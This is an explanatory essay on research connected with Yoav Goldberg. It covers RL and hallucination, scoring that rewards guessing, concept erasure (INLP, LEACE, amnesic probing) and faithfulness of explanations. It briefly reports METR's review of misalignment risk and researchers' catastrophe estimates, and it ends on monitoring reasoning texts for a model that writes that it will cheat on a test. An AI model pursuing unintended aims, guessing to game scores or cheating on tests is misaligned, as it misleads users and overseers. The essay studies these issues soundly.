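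METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, provides the most useful evidence on how reassuring this is. In October 2026 it reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models, meaning that they pursue aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

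This supports Goldberg's ranking for the models of mid-2026, but the ranking is unlikely to hold for long, because developers are working hard to remove the limits that METR was relying on. Some researchers think disaster could come soon. Wennerberg reports that the AI Futures Project now predicts an AI able to match an AI company's researchers in 2027. Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, gives perhaps a 20 percent chance that misalignment will prevent people from living normally within a year, whether through death, war or other collateral damage. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10 percent. These are personal judgements with no past cases to check them against, but if they are even roughly right, the larger danger is also near.

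### How training can teach a model to make things up

Goldberg did not explain what makes AI advice "random" in his post. One plausible cause is that models invent answers, a problem he had written about two and a half years earlier. This connection is an inference that Goldberg did not argue for himself.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023), Goldberg asked why developers need reinforcement learning when they could just show a model good answers. In January he had described RLHF as learning from demonstrations and found it the least interesting of ChatGPT's additions. By April he distinguished RLHF from demonstrations and argued that a model like ChatGPT needed it. He credited the central argument to a talk by John Schulman, then a researcher at OpenAI, and said he was mostly repeating it in more words.

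Supervised fine-tuning gives the model an answer to copy, whereas in reinforcement learning the model writes its own answer and a person or program scores it. Reinforcement learning is harder because the score comes only at the end, so the training method has to work out which parts of the answer contributed to it, and because human scorers are slow and expensive.

A common argument for using reinforcement learning despite its difficulty is that there are many good ways to phrase an answer, while supervised training penalises all but one. Goldberg was not convinced, because supervised training works well in practice. He gave more weight to the argument from learning theory that a learner gains a great deal from hearing when it is wrong. Suppose a teacher is thinking of the even numbers and offers 2, 8 and 14 as examples. A student who guesses that every whole number qualifies will never see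 an example that contradicts the guess. If the student can ask about 7, an honest teacher will say no, which reveals the mistake.

Schulman's argument concerns questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge. It does not apply to requests to summarise a supplied text, which already contains the information, or to write a story, where invention is welcome.

Suppose the training data include a question about where an obscure chemist was born, along with the correct town. If the model picked up this fact in earlier training, it learns to answer such questions from facts it has already learned. If it did not, the training still teaches it to produce the town. It may memorise this one answer, which Goldberg considered harmless but not very useful. Or it may generalise, as developers normally want, and learn to name a plausible town whenever somebody asks about an unfamiliar chemist.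 The people who prepared the data cannot tell which questions will have this effect, because they do not know which facts the model has already learned.

When the model writes its own answers, invented towns are usually wrong and receive low scores. Goldberg expected that over time the model would learn to rely on its knowledge or say "I don't know". He saw a practical difficulty, since the scorer can't reward "I don't know" if the model never says it. Developers can start with some supervised examples of abstaining, but the model may then abstain too often.

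He suggested high scores for correct answers, medium-low scores for abstaining and strongly negative scores for wrong answers, without giving numbers. Suppose a correct answer earns 4 points, "I don't know" earns 1 and a wrong answer loses 4. If p is the probability that the model's answer is correct, answering earns on average

4p − 4(1 − p) = 8p − 4.

This is more than the 1 point for abstaining only when p is above 0.625, so the model should answer when it is more than 62.5 percent sure. At 50 percent, answering earns nothing on average, so abstaining is better. At 90 percent, answering earns 3.2 points on average. If a wrong answer loses 12 points instead of 4, the threshold rises to about 81 percent. Goldberg was right that such scores are "not easy to get right", because the best threshold depends on the use. Someone who wants ideas for a pub quiz can tolerate more guessing than someone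 who wants the dose of a medicine.

For this to work, the model also needs an internal signal of whether it is likely to be right. Goldberg had doubted in January that models know what they know, but Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues had already found encouraging evidence in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). When large models answered multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, the probabilities they gave to their answers fairly closely matched how often those answers were correct. A model can learn from scoring to use such a signal when it decides whether to answer.

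### How much of the argument is provable

Goldberg wrote that the argument, unlike the others, "provably holds". He did not give a formal proof, but part of the argument is easy to prove. If one model has learned the chemist's birthplace and another has not, the first should output the town and the second should output "I don't know". A single set of training answers written in advance gives both models the same target, which must be wrong for one of them.

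Researchers would need experiments to find out how much damage the wrong target does. A model might learn from one bad example to invent birthplaces in general, or it might learn almost nothing. The other half of the argument is not provable either, because reinforcement learning discourages invention only if the scorer can recognise it. A person who rates answers without looking up the facts may give a convincing invention full marks.

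An obvious way around the problem is to measure what the model knows before training it. Meta describes doing this for Llama 3 in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). It took passages from the model's earlier training text, had the model write questions about them, and sampled several of the model's answers to each question. Where the answers were consistently wrong, the model generated a refusal to use as the training example. The final step can then be ordinary supervised training, with "I don't know" as the target for the questions the model consistently got wrong.

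Goldberg defines reinforcement learning broadly enough to avoid this objection. He counts any method that uses an external scoring function, while many researchers reserve the term for particular techniques. Meta's procedure scores the model's own answers, so he could reasonably call it reinforcement learning. But then "we must use RL" means only that developers have to check the model's own output at some point. That conclusion is sensible, but weaker than the one many readers would draw from the sentence.

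Gekhman, Yona and colleagues tested the claim about supervised training in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024). They questioned one of Google's models repeatedly to find out which facts it could already give correctly, then fine-tuned it on different mixtures of those facts and new ones. The model learned the new facts more slowly. As it learned them, it gave more wrong answers about other facts it had previously got right. Stopping the training early prevented most of these extra errors.

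This supports Goldberg's warning but not all of his explanation. He thought that memorising an unknown answer was harmless and that the danger came from generalising from it. In the experiment, unknown examples did little harm until the model had learned them, so the damage appeared as the model memorised them. The test used short factual questions and one model, and it counted wrong answers without giving credit for abstaining.

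Goldberg pointed out an extra problem with training one model on another's answers, which is that the two models probably contain different knowledge. The new model may learn to make up answers to questions that only the old model could answer correctly, and to decline questions that it could have answered itself. The practice has since become routine, as with the Hebrew model Dicta-LM. Its developers' filter for refusals addresses the unnecessary refusals but not the encouragement to make up answers.

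OpenAI researchers later traced part of the problem to pretraining. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that a model will make some errors even if its training text contains none, because facts such as birthdays follow no pattern. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, the researchers expect the model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong before any fine-tuning. So although supervised answers can make invention worse, they are not its only source.

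Kalai and colleagues also explain why later training often fails to remove made-up answers. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They recommend that tests penalise errors and state in the question how confident a model should be before answering.

OpenAI illustrated the difference by comparing two of its models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last column applies the scores from the example above.

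| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Average score with +4, +1 and −4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | −2.03 |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | +0.36 |

o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the other model, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning extensively on both. Goldberg expected that a model trained this way would get bad scores for made-up answers in the long run, which was too optimistic as a general claim about reinforcement learning. It holds when the scoring penalizes a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance, as he proposed.

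Goldberg also predicted that scoring would become cheaper as models took over from people. He suggested that developers keep the human-written answers but use them only as references. The model would write its own response, and a second model would check whether it means the same as the reference or adds facts the reference lacks. Models now do much of the scoring in training, and developers can test program code by running it.

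This works less well for the advice that worried him in 2025. A scorer can look up a chemist's birthplace, but when a minister asks whether a ceasefire will hold, there is no reference answer yet, and the minister may act before there is one.

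## Removing concepts from a model to test what it uses

A language model encodes each word or text as a list of numbers, called a representation or vector. To find out what information the numbers contain, researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that predicts a property from them, such as whether a word is a noun. If the probe does well, the numbers must contain that information in some form. But the model may never use it, just as an accent can reveal where someone grew up without affecting what they say.

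Goldberg and his colleagues at Bar-Ilan proposed the more direct test of removing the property and seeing whether the model gets worse. This requires a reliable way to remove the property, and two of Goldberg's earlier studies had shown that a property can easily seem gone when it is still there.

### Traits that survived removal

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, trained neural networks on simple tasks with tweets, such as predicting whether a tweet had contained a positive or a negative emoji, or whether it had mentioned another user. They balanced the data so that a random guess about the author's race, gender or age group would be right half the time. The tasks did not require information about these traits, but a separate classifier could still predict them from the networks' representations better than chance.

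They then tried adversarial training, in which a second classifier, the adversary, is trained to predict the trait while the main network is trained both to do its task and to make the adversary fail. The adversary's accuracy fell to about 50 percent and stayed there, so the method seemed to work perfectly. But when they trained a new classifier on the finished network's representations, using the same design as the adversary and the same tweets, it recovered some information about the trait every time.

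| Task | Trait | Recovered without adversary | Recovered after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emoji | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mention | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

A plausible reason is that the adversary has to keep up with a network that is still changing, while the fresh classifier learns from a fixed one. Using five adversaries at once reduced the figure for race in the emoji task to 54.8 percent, but nothing Elazar and Goldberg tried removed the traits completely. However, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) point out in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that a trait can remain in a representation without the network using it, so the leak shows only that the network could discriminate.

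Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, found a similar problem with word embeddings. Researchers had measured a word's gender bias by how far it lay along the direction from "she" to "he". One method for reducing this bias edited finished embeddings so that gender-neutral words had no component in that direction. Another trained new embeddings with most of the gender information in a single number, which developers could leave out.

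Gonen and Goldberg took the 500 words that had originally leaned most towards each gender and had a program sort all 1,000 into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the original leanings for 99.9 percent of the words before the embeddings were edited and 92.5 percent afterwards. With the newly trained embeddings, they matched for 85.6 percent. Gonen and Goldberg also trained a classifier on 1,000 gendered words and tested it on 4,000 others. It was right for 88.9 percent of those words with the edited embeddings and 96.5 percent with the newly trained ones.

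The bias survives because changing word vectors along one direction barely alters most of the distances between them. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". A program that screens job applications could learn to favour men from such associations alone.

### How Iterative Nullspace Projection works

Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, stopped choosing the gender direction by hand and trained classifiers to find it. Their method, Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), starts with a linear classifier, which multiplies each number in a vector by a weight, adds up the results and decides according to the total. The weights define a direction w, and the classifier's decision depends only on how far a vector extends in that direction. INLP subtracts that part from every vector. If w has length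 1, the new vector is

x − (w · x)w,

where w · x is the total that the classifier computes. Suppose that x = (2, 1) and w = (0.6, 0.8). Then w · x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and the new vector is (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6). The classifier's total for this vector is 0.48 − 0.48 = 0. It will be 0 for every other edited vector too, so the classifier can no longer tell them apart.

Other directions may still reveal the property, so INLP trains a new classifier on the edited vectors, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new linear classifier does no better than always guessing the most common answer. The name comes from the nullspace of a classifier, the set of vectors for which the classifier's total is zero.

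Ravfogel and colleagues ran 35 rounds of INLP on a set of word embeddings. A linear classifier's accuracy at separating male-leaning from female-leaning words fell from 100 percent to 49.3 percent. Removing just ten of the directions INLP had learned lowered accuracy to 54.4 percent, while removing ten that the researchers had defined with pairs such as "woman" and "man" lowered it only to 80.7 percent. The embeddings seemed to keep their other meanings, and on one test of word similarity they matched human judgements better than before.

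However, a small neural network, which can combine the numbers in non-linear ways, still recovered gender 85.0 percent of the time. Professions also tended to stay close to words that had originally leaned toward the same gender, so INLP only partly solved the problem Gonen and Goldberg had found.

The researchers also used INLP on a program that predicts people's professions from online biographies. Such programs recognise some professions more reliably in women and others in men. With representations from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, the typical gap between the sexes fell from 18.4 to 9.5 percentage points, but accuracy fell from 80.9 to 75.2 percent. With simple word counts, the gap fell from 20.3 to 12.4 points and accuracy rose slightly. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that INLP does not protect against non-linear classifiers and that users must check the results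 themselves.

### Amnesic probing

In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues used INLP to test which grammatical properties BERT uses to predict words. They removed one property at a time from its final representations and measured how often it still produced the right word. Almost any edit lowers accuracy to some degree, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to produce, so it was right 94 percent of the time before any removal.

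| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common answer | Directions removed | Words right, random removal | Words right, property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Parts of speech, fine | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% |
| Names of people, places etc. | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% |
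| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 58.5% | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% |

Removing information about coarse parts of speech did much more damage than removing random directions, which suggests that BERT uses that information. When the researchers hid the word to be predicted, the damage was greatest for small grammatical words. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 percent on conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent on nouns. In some sentences BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say".

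Phrase boundaries gave the opposite result. A probe could find them easily, but BERT predicted words slightly better without them. Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between a probe's accuracy and the property's importance for prediction. Six properties are too few to rule out a correlation, but the phrase-boundary result shows that a probe can succeed with information the model doesn't need at that point. BERT may have used the boundaries earlier, since its predictions got somewhat worse when the researchers hid the word and removed phrase boundaries from the middle layers.

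The figures for grammatical relations are much less convincing. BERT's vectors have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions left almost nothing, and random removal did nearly as much damage. The researchers also gave the correct labels back to the edited model and retrained its last step. Accuracy recovered fully for coarse parts of speech but reached only 73.8 percent for grammatical relations, so INLP had also removed other information.

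### Removing too much or too little

Kumar and colleagues argue that INLP tends to remove the wrong information whenever the property being removed is correlated with the model's task. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that a classifier for gender may also use features that encode profession, even if the gender features alone are enough to classify everyone correctly.

The earlier calculation can illustrate the damage. Suppose the first number in each vector encodes profession and the second encodes gender. Removing the direction (0, 1) would turn (2, 1) into (2, 0), which erases gender and leaves profession unchanged. But if the classifier has learned the slanted direction (0.6, 0.8), removing it turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6). The vector for someone with the same profession number and the opposite gender, (2, −1), becomes (1.76, −1.32). Their profession numbers now differ because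 of gender, so a program that used only profession would treat the two people differently.

Kumar and colleagues tested this with classifiers that they had trained not to use the property, so removing it should have made no difference. But when the property was correlated with the task, INLP eventually left a classifier that detects contradictions between sentences guessing at random. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on the property. The comparison with random directions might not reveal the mistake, because random directions are less likely to contain the features that matter for the task. Giving the labels back is a better check, though it can also miss the problem if the property predicts the task's answers well.

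Later methods remove much less. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) introduced mean projection, which removes the direction between the average vectors of two groups. This one step hid gender from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and disturbed the other words less. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022), which Goldberg co-wrote, treats removal as a game. One side looks for the best linear predictor of the property, while the other chooses a fixed number of directions to remove so that even the best predictor does badly. The paper's method, R-LACE, can therefore look for the smallest set of directions that works, whereas INLP removes one classifier's directions after another and may remove more than it needs to.

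Belrose and colleagues, who included Ravfogel but not Goldberg, then proved in *LEACE* (2023) that linear classifiers can do no better than guessing if and only if the average vector is the same for every value of the property. They also found an exact formula, called LEACE, that makes the averages equal while changing the vectors as little as possible. When they repeated amnesic probing, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, compared with 360 for INLP.

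Non-linear classifiers can still tell two classes apart when their averages are equal. If the vectors for nouns form a cluster and those for verbs form a ring around it, the averages are the same and LEACE changes nothing, but distance from the centre separates them perfectly. Belrose and colleagues suspect that no practical method can block every non-linear classifier without damaging other information. This matters for amnesic probing because a model's later layers are non-linear. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from BERT's early layers, later layers recovered most of it. So if removing a property does no harm, the model may still be using what is left of it.

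Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the original BERT experiments. This is how often BERT still produced the right word, compared with 94.1 percent before removal:

| Property | INLP | Random, same number as INLP | LEACE | Random, same number as LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% | 4.7% | 86.8% | 93.7% |
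| Parts of speech, fine | 14.6% | 4.9% | 71.0% | 94.0% |
| Parts of speech, coarse | 73.0% | 90.2% | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than removing the property in two of the three cases, so those two results are no evidence that BERT uses the property. With LEACE, removing the property did more damage in all three cases. This supports the original conclusion that BERT uses all three properties, but the original estimates of how much it uses them were far too high. Removing grammatical relations reduced performance by 87 points in 2020 and by only 7 with LEACE. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not have the data to repeat the experiments on phrase boundaries. They also found that many researchers were still citing INLP without mentioning the better methods.

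Researchers have since applied LEACE to newer models and other subjects. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025), for example, describes using it to remove the distinction between political and non-political content from language models' representations. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that LEACE, a linear method, reliably made features harder for a network to learn, while all the quadratic methods it tested backfired.

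Even linear removal can be incomplete within part of a dataset. Ravfogel and colleagues noted in 2020 that gender could be undetectable across all professions together but still detectable among nurses alone. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026), which uses LEACE as its main method, therefore treats removal across the whole dataset and within each group as separate requirements. It also examines SPLINCE, a successor to LEACE that preserves the relation between the representations and the task's correct answers, which partly addresses the objection that removal harms performance on the task.

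### Explanations that people find convincing

An explanation of a model's output is also a claim about what the model used. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model reached its output, and plausible if people find it convincing. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is plausible but unfaithful, the judge may rely on reasoning that the program never used.

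Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human opinion cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model worked would not need an explanation. They also argue that an explanation can help people make better decisions without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers. Jacovi and Goldberg expect that no explanation will be perfectly faithful, since every explanation simplifies, so they want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

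Newer models write out long passages of reasoning before they answer, and these can look like faithful explanations. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether people can tell which sentences in these passages influence later ones. They had DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B solve 15 school maths problems, then deleted one sentence of the reasoning at a time and had the model write a later sentence again. If the new sentence meant something very different, they counted the deleted one as a cause.

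The researchers asked 80 people with university degrees which one of four earlier sentences had caused a given sentence. Participants also saw how the sentence would have begun without the cause. They answered 29 percent of the 50 questions correctly, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and nobody reached 50 percent. On the 25 questions where at least half of the participants agreed, the most popular answer was correct 40 percent of the time. Experience with AI made no significant difference. Participants scored 37.8 percent on DeepSeek's texts, but their 20.9 percent on Qwen's was worse than guessing.

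In one example, a runner does 60-metre sprints. The model wrote "Each sprint is 60 meters", after an earlier sentence had repeated that figure from the problem. Deleting the earlier sentence had no effect, probably because the model could still see the problem. Deleting the sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step" did have an effect, and the model instead started to work out what it should find first.

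This is good evidence that people misjudge what prompts a model's next sentence, but weaker evidence about how the model reaches its answer. After a deletion, the model might make the same point two sentences later and get the same result. If two sentences contain the same fact, deleting either one may change nothing even though the model needs the fact. The problems were also so easy that both models solved them all, perhaps without needing much of the reasoning they wrote. Levy and colleagues expect similar results in other subjects but did not test any, so the title is rather broad by the standard Goldberg had applied to other people's papers.

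Some researchers also want to read these texts to catch misbehaving models. That can be easier, because a reader who sees a model write that it will cheat on a test does not need to know which earlier sentence led to the plan.
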